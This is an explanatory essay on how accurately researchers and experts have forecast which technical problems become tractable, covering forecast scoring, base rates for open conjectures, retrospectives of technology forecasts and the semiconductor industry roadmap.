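# How well researchers forecast which technical problems will become tractable

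## What does it mean to forecast that a problem will become tractable, and how can such a forecast be scored?

Forecasting tractability means predicting which unsolved technical problems researchers will be able to solve. A problem is tractable when people can solve it with a realistic amount of further effort, using methods and tools that exist or soon will. People make such forecasts, mostly without writing them down, when scientists pick a topic, funders choose among proposals, and companies schedule a product around a part that nobody can yet build.

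Forecasts that a problem will become tractable matter a good deal in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers divide their effort among competing research agendas, each a long-term programme of work built on one idea of how to solve a large problem. How far they should trust their own judgement about which agenda will succeed depends partly on how accurate such judgements have been in other fields. Checking that accuracy first requires knowing what a forecaster claimed.

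### Four judgements

Protein folding is one example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and for decades biologists wanted to compute the shape from the sequence. In December 1999, IBM announced a $100 million, five-year project to build a supercomputer called Blue Gene, which would first model how proteins fold (Peterson, 1999, *Simplicity makes for superfast computing*). IBM wanted the machine by 2005, and Crease (2003) wrote in *IBM gears up to gene challenge* that it could transform medical science.

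Somebody who shared those hopes in 1999 held four separate beliefs: that computers could solve the problem, that they would do so by about 2005, that they would do it by brute simulation, and that the solution would matter for medicine. The answer came in 2020 from AlphaFold2, a system built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. According to *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It*, its predicted structures were over 90% accurate, and the organizer of the field's main competition declared the problem "largely solved". The first belief was therefore right, but the second was off by fifteen years, and the third was wrong because AlphaFold2 learned from known structures instead of simulating the physics. AlphaFold2 also predicts only the finished shape, not the path the chain takes to reach it, so the score of a 1999 forecast about "folding" would be open to dispute if it didn't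 specify which of these it meant.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who had worked on the problem for over a decade, erred in the other direction. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that even after seeing the first AlphaFold in 2018, he did not expect results like AlphaFold2's until the end of the 2020s. In his post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he wrote that the 2018 result was within the usual expectations of academic progress. He was right that the problem was solvable, but the date he expected was several years too late.

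The fourth belief is the hardest to check. Sosnick, in *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker*, remarks on how often he now hears the expression "I alphafolded it". This shows that biologists find the tool useful, but it doesn't establish whether medicine has changed. Mathematics offers a clearer example of the difference between solving a problem and getting what one wanted from it. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest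 Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge himself called it unreadable. The proof has not yet given people the explanation they expected of why the hypothesis is true.

A bet on a research agenda is a bet on all four judgements together, so its chance of success can be low even when each probability seems reasonably high. Suppose a researcher gives a 90% chance that a problem is solvable at all, a 50% chance that it is solved by 2035 if it is solvable, a 30% chance that this agenda supplies that solution, and a 50% chance that the solution matters. Multiplying these gives the bet about a 7% chance of success.

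### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

To be scored, a forecast needs an event, a deadline and a probability. For example, a forecast that a problem has a 30% chance of being solved by the end of 2035 can be scored once the problem is solved or the deadline passes. The claim that a problem is "solvable in principle" has no deadline, so no amount of waiting can prove it wrong.

Forecasters can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Discrimination is how well they separate events that will happen from those that won't, even if their probabilities are too high or too low. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower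 scores are better.

In a hypothetical example, two forecasters, Anna and Ben, estimate the chance that researchers will solve each of five problems within ten years. The researchers solve two of them in that time.

| Problem | Outcome | Anna's forecast | Squared gap | Ben's forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | 40% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.01 |
| B | open | 40% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.36 |
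| C | solved | 40% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 |
| D | open | 40% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.25 |
| E | open | 40% | 0.16 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | 0.240 | | 0.164 |

Anna expected two of the five problems to be solved, and two were. Her calibration is perfect, as far as five questions can show, but her forecasts are useless to anyone deciding which problem to fund. Ben expected 3.2 solutions, which is far too many, but he ranked the two solved problems highest, and his score is better than Anna's. If he learned from his record and lowered every forecast by 20 percentage points, his score would improve to 0.108. No such correction would help Anna, because she gave every problem the same probability. For choosing among agendas, discrimination is a scarcer and more valuable skill than calibration.

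A score means little without a baseline forecast to compare it with, meaning a simple rule that takes no expertise. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Always answering "nothing gets solved" scores 0.40 here, but it would score 0.05 on a list of a hundred hard problems of which five are solved. An expert forecasting that list would have to score below 0.05 to show any skill.

Five questions are also far too few to tell skill from luck. If problem A had stayed open, Ben's score would have been 0.324 and Anna's 0.200, so a single outcome would have reversed their ranking. Researchers make perhaps a handful of large bets in a career, and each takes years to resolve, so almost nobody has a long enough personal record to judge their skill.

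### Base rates for things that have never happened

A base rate is the frequency with which things of the same kind have happened before. An unsolved problem's own record can't provide an accurate base rate, because it contains only failures and would imply a zero chance of success, even though unsolved problems are sometimes solved.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this. His method assumes that each year of work has the same unknown chance of success, and that before any work is done, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), as if one imaginary success and one imaginary failure had been added to the record. A problem that has gone unsolved through 50 years of work therefore has a 1/52 chance of being solved next year. The chance that it stays unsolved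 for ten more years is the product of the chances of failure in each year, 51/52 × 52/53 × … × 60/61, which simplifies to 51/61. The chance of a solution within the decade is therefore 10/61, or about 16%.

The rule's assumptions are strange. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out that the rule implies any project has a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on how long one attempt is assumed to last. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if an attempt lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

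Davidson addresses this by basing the first-year chance on comparable projects. For artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, he favoured 1/300. After 50 years of failure, this gives a 1/350 chance of success in the next year and just under 3% within ten years. The same 50 years lower Laplace's estimate much further, from 1/2 to 1/52. Davidson's changes less because someone who already expected a problem to take a long time should learn little from early failures. One critic in the discussion of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and so cannot have a sensible probability.

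Alternatively, a forecast can be based on how often past problems were solved. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of which had been settled. They found that a constant rate of about 1% a year fitted the data adequately. At that rate, any open conjecture has roughly a 10% chance of being settled within ten years, whatever its age. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, fitted a similar list and got a half-life of 117 years, or about 6% a decade. Both lists contain only conjectures that people remember. Hisano and Sornette suspected that many problems solved within a few years or decades never became famous enough to be listed, so the true rate for ordinary problems is probably higher.

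Depending on the method, the estimate for the same problem is 16%, 10%, 6% or 3%. These estimates vary widely, but none is consistent with the view that the problem is about to be solved or that it never will be.

All of these estimates treat past years as a guide to future ones, so new tools can make them wrong. A rough way to detect this is to count solutions to the 84 conjectures still open in Hisano and Sornette's list. At 1% a year each, they should produce a little under one solution a year. The chance of two or more in one year is about 20%, but five or more should happen by chance only about one year in 600. Single cases are weaker evidence, since anyone can pick out the problems that happened to be solved. Still, Laplace's rule at the start of 2026 would have given the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, about a 0.6% chance of being resolved that year, and the unit distance conjecture,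 a 1946 question about points in the plane, about 1.2%. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and disproved the unit distance conjecture, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes models resolving conjectures that had stumped people for decades. After a change like that, it makes sense to restart the count, because decades of failure with pencil and paper are a poor guide to the next year with the new machines.

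### The objection that nobody can predict new knowledge

Some philosophers think it is confused to forecast which problems will become tractable. The classic argument is in Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book aimed at Marx and others who claimed to have found the laws of history. In *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, McDonough (2021) summarizes Popper as arguing that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that no scientific method can predict this growth, and that therefore nobody can predict the course of history. Popper supported the second step by writing that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". For example, a mathematician who could predict next year's proof line by line would already have it.

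The physicist David Deutsch took up the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), using an example he repeated to Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. Someone forecasting energy supply in 1900 could not have included nuclear energy, because radioactivity had only recently been discovered and nobody knew it could yield power. Deutsch went further than this example requires in a 2011 talk, summarized in *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, where he argued that even probabilities have no valid use here because the forecaster does not know what the possible outcomes are.

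The usual reply is that one can forecast when a discovery will be made without knowing what it will be. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that Popper's conclusion follows only from defining "future knowledge" as whatever we do not know now, and that we can still predict a good deal about what people will come to accept. It mentions in passing that some people in the early twentieth century foresaw television with no idea how to build a set. Unsolved problems suit this kind of forecast especially well, because the question already exists and only the answer is missing. Someone can predict that a conjecture will be settled by 2040 without knowing how, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which.

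Hisano and Sornette tried this kind of forecast, which ignores a problem's content, on P versus NP. That problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. An earlier estimate in *New Scientist*, based on just 18 solved problems, had given even odds of an answer by 2024; Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%. The question is still open, which is only weak evidence against a 41% forecast, but the figure has a different flaw. At a constant rate of 1% a year, a problem posed in 1971, as this one was, has a 41% chance of being solved within 53 years. By 2012, when they made the forecast, it had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and at the same rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only about 11%. They also mention the growing number of mathematicians, but the match with 41% suggests that they forgot to condition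 on the failures so far.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought long-range prediction could work for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system, and that trends can be useful to observe even though they can reverse when conditions change. Research is not stationary. Hisano and Sornette found that the stock of conjectures was growing by about 2% a year, and admitted that this growth largely hid the pattern they were looking for. Deutsch accepts some judgements about whether a problem can be solved. He told Walker that it would be a mistake to say people will cure ageing within a given number of years, but that he knows of nothing in biology that makes a cure impossible.

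The objection therefore applies more to some of the four judgements than to others. It is strongest against forecasts of method, because naming in detail the method that will work comes close to having the solution, and against any date that depends on a tool nobody has imagined. It is weak against forecasts of whether a problem can be solved, and against frequencies over large groups of similar problems while the tools stay much the same. Deutsch's stronger claim, that probabilities never apply, can be tested. If events that forecasters give a 30% chance keep happening about 30% of the time, those probabilities are informative.

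### What distorts a track record

Even an honest tally of past forecasts can mislead. The most familiar problem is that old forecasts are often vague, which makes them hard to score. Crease's "could transform medical science" has no date or threshold, and "could" is compatible with any outcome.

Forecasts also change what people work on. McDonough notes that Marx, by publishing his account of capitalism's flaws, showed capitalists how to avoid the revolution he predicted. In research, a forecast more often helps bring about what it predicts. IBM's press release called protein folding a "grand challenge", which the company defined partly as a problem that becomes a focus of interest for a scientific community. If an announcement like that attracts people and money and the problem is then solved, the forecaster looks prescient, but some of the credit belongs to the people the forecast attracted.

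The least visible distortion in these scores comes from problems that researchers abandon. Suppose a field's leaders judge 50 problems hopeless and give each a 5% chance of being solved, so everyone abandons them and none is solved. The leaders earn a Brier score of 0.0025, where 0 is perfect. Now suppose a serious attempt would have solved 15 of the 50. Scored on whether such an attempt would have succeeded, the same forecasts earn about 0.27, worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Nobody can observe this second score because nobody made the attempts. The forecasts discouraged the work that could have proved them wrong, and the lack of solutions then made them look accurate.

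This makes Laplace's rule unreliable too, because people may have worked on a problem for very few of the 50 years it has been open. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems. Signpost News reported that when AI systems began to solve them, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London observed that most of the early successes were on problems that had received little attention. The age of those problems was therefore almost no guide to their difficulty.

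Forecasters can partly protect themselves by making the claim conditional, for example "if five people work on this for three years, the chance of a solution is 20%". To test the claim, someone has to put five people on a few of the problems that look hopeless, preferably chosen at random, and few funders would want to do that. Cheap AI labour makes the experiment easier in mathematics, where a system can try every problem on a list, so nobody has to decide first which ones deserve the effort.

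## How accurate have experts' long-range technology forecasts been?

Several research teams have checked old technology forecasts against what happened, and their headline accuracy figures range from 14% to 89%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between fields and methods, but much of it comes from how each team chose its forecasts and what it counted as a success.

### What the retrospectives found

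The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 (remarkable) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45% were accurate by this standard. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and its worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

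Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree that 90–95% of these innovations were very likely to arrive by 2000. Muehlhauser points out that they gave chances of up to 83% to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so the hundred on the main list should have had chances above 83%. Without the second list, their statement could mean only that most of the hundred had a good chance. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than answering 50% every time.

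In work for the US Defense Department, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored about 300 forecasts for *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened and the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, which is three years either way for a ten-year forecast. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38–39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more, covering population, economics and energy as well as technology. Of the 435 forecasts her team could verify, 35% succeeded, and the rate for technology alone was 37%.

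Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy in their own study. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world as a finished and tested system, a commercial product or an experimental deployment. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

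Japan has the longest record. Its government has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971, asking when hundreds of technical advances would arrive over the next 30 years. These are Delphi surveys, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) credits the method to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, and explains that it limits the influence of dominant personalities. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the state of the topics in the first five surveys roughly twenty years after each one:

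| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970–71) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

### Why the figures disagree

The accuracy of the Japanese forecasts depends heavily on whether partly realised topics count as successes. The fifth survey's experts were right about 68% of the topics if they count, and about 10% if they don't. The share of fully realised topics fell in every survey, from 28% to 10%, while the share that was fully or partly realised was slightly higher at the end than at the start. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) says later surveys asked more about fundamental science. That may be one reason for the fall, because it is harder to say that scientists have fully understood something than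 that a product exists.

A topic can also fail for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. If nobody wants a technology any more, it won't appear, even though the expert who thought it feasible may have been right. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) revisited the surveys of the 1990s partly to analyse why topics had not been realised. Kott and Perconti handled the same problem by asking whether a technology was ready for use, regardless of whether any army had bought it. Their result rises from 76% to 81% under a looser measure that counts every statement that was at least half true, and to 89% under another that counts every statement that pointed to an active and promising line of research. By that last measure, a forecaster would get credit for naming an unsolved problem that people are still working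 on.

Differences in how the studies treated dates explain some of the gap between Kott and Perconti's 76% and the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts. If someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain sensor in 2020, and it was ready in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the sensor existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the sensor came fifteen years early, outside their margin of seven and a half years. Mullins's team found extreme cases of this, such as a 1964 forecast that soldiers would be using a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been around since 1942. The researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the forecaster.

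Measured accuracy also depends on which forecasts assessors include and how they reword them. When NISTEP assessed the first Japanese survey, it used 530 of the 644 topics. It described these as the topics forecast to arrive before 1991, plus later ones that had already arrived. Including the later ones could only raise the success rate. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements. They also changed wording such as "possible if research succeeds" to "will be available", and removing these caveats probably made their forecasters look less accurate than they were.

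Judges may also have a stake in the result. Kott and Perconti were the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, and all ten of their judges worked for the Army. They concluded that long-range forecasts can usefully guide research spending. The judges' scores may still be right, but scores from outside judges would have been more convincing. Kott and Perconti also published in 2018, two years before the forecasts came due.

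Most of these success rates also lack a baseline. Mullins did publish one, estimating that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. She reported that every forecasting method did better than that, but her statistical test could not show this. She assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for evidence that it was worse. Expert opinion passed despite succeeding only 17% of the time, because 58 forecasts were too few to show that it was worse than guessing. Trend extrapolation, formal models and scenarios did score clearly above 21%.

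### How much old forecasts can teach

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts when making grants. He was disappointed with the results, and *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives seven reasons why people learn so little from such exercises.

Some forecasts are too vague to assess. A 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 included no standard of reliability. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at 232 million in 2000, but the two sources that Mullins's team found disagreed, and one of them counted only from age 15. Her team extracted 761 forecasts that seemed specific enough to assess, but more than 300 of them could not be verified. If those were harder or stranger than the rest,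 the published success rates are misleading.

Muehlhauser's third objection is that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, without which their calibration can't be checked. His fourth is that there is seldom a baseline to show how easy their questions were. He did not find the random-guess models of Fye and Mullins convincing, and Mullins's model oddly assumes that every event happens within a 59-year window, although many forecast events never happen.

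He also objects that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate when nobody planned to check their work. No experiment assigned forecasting methods at random, so a method may look good only because people used it on easier questions. Finally, today's forecasters may differ from those of the 1960s. Muehlhauser's colleagues, for instance, had practised calibration and knew to start from base rates.

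These objections weaken some conclusions more than others. Without probabilities or baselines, a figure such as 45% or 76% is almost useless as a measure of skill. Weak incentives and poor training suggest that careful forecasters could beat the historical record. Comparisons between fields within a single study are safer because the same judges applied the same rule to each field, though the questions may still have been easier in some fields than in others.

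Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock's questions had fixed sets of possible answers, so he knew how well random guessing would do. But when he published in 2005, few of the forecasts for more than five years ahead had come due.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, was more positive in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He chose the "Big Three" of science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they were famous for their stories and he wanted to avoid choosing people because their predictions had come true. One reader doubted that this had worked, because writers whose futures soon looked ridiculous may be less likely to become classics.

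Readers also disputed the scoring. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that a continent-wide radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The scorers marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. After a reader objected, the person who collected the data agreed to change the rating to ambiguous, but the reader replied that the prediction was a complete miss.

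A harsher review of the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists found that all of them had poor records. It put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, while an admirer had put it at 86% for the same list of predictions, so the gap comes from how the predictions were scored. The reviewer found better records among people with deep knowledge of the field they were predicting, but had picked those people from memory, so the comparison is weak. The economist Bryan Caplan got everything right, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims.

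Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was not related to it at all. People were also significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself. This suggests that even a researcher who correctly foresees a solution should be less sure that it will matter.

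### Field, method and horizon

The most consistent finding is that forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other fields. Albright's panel rated about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication as correct, and 50% or fewer in each of the eight other fields. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the others. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information had an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

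Forecasts about weapons aimed at visible targets had the lowest score, 0.50, partly because the nine statements in that group include two pairs that nearly contradict each other, one on lasers and one on electromagnetic guns. Some of the nine were therefore almost bound to be wrong.

Albright's explanation is that computing power was already rising and its cost falling in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Another possibility is that forecasters are optimistic about every field, and computing was the one that advanced as fast as they expected. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of the computing advances that forecasters failed to predict, and Kott and Perconti admit that they did not count such omissions. Under either explanation, the record in computing is a poor guide to problems that lack a steady measure of progress, including many open research problems.

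The evidence on method looks strong at first. These are Mullins's results for the five methods with enough forecasts to compare, with the share that came true at any date calculated from her counts:

| Method | Forecasts | Came true on time | Came true at any date | Average date error, if it came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
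| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

However, almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. According to the National Research Council, RAND asked participants for breakthroughs that were feasible within 50 years and urgently needed, which invites people to list what they hope for. The numerical trend forecasts came mainly from three documents, with success rates from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for a NASA report on space. Those two rates differ by more than the overall rates for trend and expert forecasts.

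The broader studies give better support for forecasting by extending trends. Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. A 2012 follow-up reached the same conclusion. It checked 1,055 forecasts from 300 documents, according to the website New Space Economy. But forecasters can extend a numerical trend only where someone has already measured one, and questions with a measured trend may be easier to forecast.

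Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years. Mullins concluded that horizon made no difference, having found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 36% beyond that. But her margin for error grew with the length of the forecast. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, and a 30-year forecast to within nine. Under her model of random guessing, these forecasts would succeed 12% and 32% of the time respectively. Forecasters therefore did nearly three times as well as chance at ten years, but hardly better than chance at thirty, which is consistent with accuracy declining at longer horizons.

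Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, since expert opinion produced the highest number of forecasts that eventually came true. They found quantitative methods better at predicting when. Mullins's later data don't support the conclusion about experts. Only a third of the expert forecasts in her sample had come true at any date, the lowest share of the five methods in the table. But nearly all of those forecasts came from one unusual document, so they don't refute the conclusion either.

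All five methods necessarily did better at predicting whether events would happen than when, because any event that happens on time also happens. Mullins found that forecasters were as likely to predict dates too early as too late, but she could measure the error only for events that had occurred. Her average therefore excludes cases such as a technology predicted for 1990 that still does not exist, where the forecast was too optimistic by an amount that nobody can yet calculate.

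Most of these lists contain almost only things that the forecasters expected to happen, so they can't show whether the forecasters could also recognise problems that would not be solved. Kott and Perconti describe one exception, a 1981 Delphi study with 18 scenarios for mental health care. The experts predicted that nine would occur within 30 years and nine would not, and they were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

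## Did industry roadmaps predict which obstacles would fall?

Most of the forecasters in those studies had little control over what they were predicting. A roadmap, by contrast, is a dated plan in which the companies or agencies that will do the work agree on technical targets and the obstacles to each. The computer-chip industry published roadmaps from 1992 to 2016, with dates and candidate methods that anyone can now compare with what happened.

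### How the chip roadmap worked

The US Semiconductor Industry Association organised the first edition, and in 1998 Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined to produce the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), 839 experts volunteered that year, more than half of them from chipmakers. They formed twelve working groups, each covering one area, such as testing, design or lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon).

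A central committee set the main targets. The most important was the half pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a memory chip. Each group then filled in tables of what its technology had to achieve to meet those targets, for every year to 2007 and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016. Each date marked when the first companies would reach volume production.

The colour of a cell showed how far along the solution was. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that they knew of none. People in the industry called the red region the "red brick wall". In a slide talk, Kahng (2002) gave a second definition of a red brick: something that requires billions of dollars of research.

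Red cells are hard to score because they covered two nearly opposite forecasts. In some cases the experts expected the industry to reach the target, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any proposed solution. In others they thought nobody would ever reach it. The colour recorded what engineers knew at the time, and the tables gave no probability that a red cell would turn yellow.

### Line widths, clock speeds and wafers

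The 2001 forecast of half pitch was very accurate. The targets were 32 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) in 2013 and 22 nm in 2016. *ITRS lithography roadmap* (Neisser and Wurm, 2012) reports that chipmakers had 32 nm in production by 2012. The tables in *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0 2015 Edition Lithography* (ITRS, 2015) give 24 nm for memory chips in 2015 and 22 nm in 2017, about a year later than forecast fifteen years ahead.

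A simple rule would have done as well as the experts' forecast. Chipmakers had traditionally shrunk their lines to about 70% of the previous width every three years, and five such steps from the 130 nm of 2001 lead to 22 nm in 2016. But the experts had to choose which trend to extend, because in the years before 2001 the interval had been closer to two years, which would have led to 9 nm by 2016. They expected a return to three-year steps, and for memory chips they were right.

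The same tables were badly wrong about clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. They gave 6.7 gigahertz (GHz) for 2007 and 28.8 GHz for 2016, when most processors still ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Kahng also showed a scenario without innovation, in which speeds would double only every six years from 2005, but even that implies about 12 GHz by 2016.

Heat was the main reason that speeds stalled. Engineers had known since the 1970s that some current leaks through a transistor when it is off, and that this leakage does not shrink along with the transistor. The 2001 tables nevertheless let the power of a high-performance chip rise from 130 watts to 288 watts by 2016. The design group did not add a power limit to its reasons for expecting slower growth in speed until the 2007 edition. It then cut the long-range forecast to about 8% a year.

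The 28.8 GHz figure may not have been a forecast. The roadmap's contributors called it a "serious mistake" to treat every number in the tables as sure to happen, and they described the exercise as a challenge to stay on the historical trends. The source note for a chart of microprocessor clock speed in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) nevertheless lists the roadmap's figures up to 2016 as "data".

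The tables also listed 2013 as the year factories would move from silicon wafers 300 mm across to 450 mm wafers, which hold more chips and so lower the cost of each. *Looking to the Future*, an article on the final edition, describes leading chips as still being made on 300 mm wafers in 2016. In this case the experts had named the obstacle, writing that it was far from clear whether the usual way of growing silicon crystals could produce 450 mm wafers at a reasonable cost.

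### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography and its rivals

Lithography tools shine light through a patterned mask, and lenses shrink the image onto the wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. In 2001 the industry was moving from 248 nm light to 193 nm and planned to go on to 157 nm. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Lithography* (2001) put the limit of such optical methods at the 65 nm generation, due in 2007, and treated the 45 nm generation, due in 2010, as beyond their reach.

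The lithography group listed several possible successors. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light with a wavelength of about 13.5 nm, so engineers had to replace lenses with mirrors in a vacuum. Electron projection sends a beam of electrons through a mask, while maskless lithography writes the pattern directly, usually with electron beams. Three other methods, using ion beams, X-rays and electrons at close range, each had support in only one region of the world.

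None of these replaced optical lithography in 2010. Engineers kept the 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer. This method, called immersion, sharpened the image more than a move to 157 nm would have, and the industry dropped 157 nm. The practical limit for a single exposure with immersion was about 40 nm, so 45 nm had been within reach of optical methods. To make smaller features, chipmakers patterned each layer in two or more steps, which was expensive but worked.

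The 2001 chart of options omitted immersion lithography. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Lithography* (2003) listed it as an option for 45 nm. The editors of that edition had to issue a correction because they had left out EUV. So the group overlooked the route the industry was about to take, but only for about two years.

EUV did eventually reach volume production, around 2019. Forecasts of its arrival became more accurate only near the end:

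| Forecast | Expected start of production | Delay, taking 2019 as the start |
|---|---|---|
| NISTEP | 2008 | 11 years |
| ITRS, 2001 | 2010, for EUV or another non-optical method | 9 years |
| Neisser and Wurm, writing about the 2011 roadmap | 2014 | 5 years |
| ITRS, 2015 | 2018 | 1 year |

The first date comes from a chart that NISTEP, the Japanese institute, took from a university laboratory. The chart also gave arrival dates of 2003 for 157 nm light and 2006 for electron projection. Neither reached mass production, and both were gone from the roadmap's chart of options by 2009. NISTEP doubted that EUV was the leading candidate, although American and European companies were already backing it.

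Yield Management Solutions (1999), a magazine from a maker of inspection equipment, reported that SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium, had already chosen to focus on EUV and a form of electron projection, setting aside X-rays and ion beams. The industry later adopted EUV. The magazine also judged that masks would be a harder problem than light sources for every candidate, which proved wrong for EUV. Neisser and Wurm (2015), in a sequel to their earlier article, ranked the weak light source as the most critical problem of the previous decade, with mask defects next. In 2015, EUV tools still had to become three or four times faster to compete on cost with the repeated patterning they were meant to replace.

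### Obstacles, dates and methods

The roadmap's experts were best at naming obstacles. Besides the trouble with large wafers and EUV masks, they foresaw that the insulating layer in each transistor would become so thin that current leaked through it. Semiconductor Digest reported that their table for this layer turned red in 2005 because manufacturing would need a new material by then. Intel introduced one in 2007.

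The experts also picked the right class of material for the insulating layer, high-k dielectrics. They named a new transistor shape, the FinFET, as one that factories might adopt by about 2007, and Intel began selling chips with it in 2012. They chose badly in lithography despite having a long list of candidates, possibly because transistor designers had a few well-studied options, whereas lithographers were comparing methods that depended on industries that did not yet exist.

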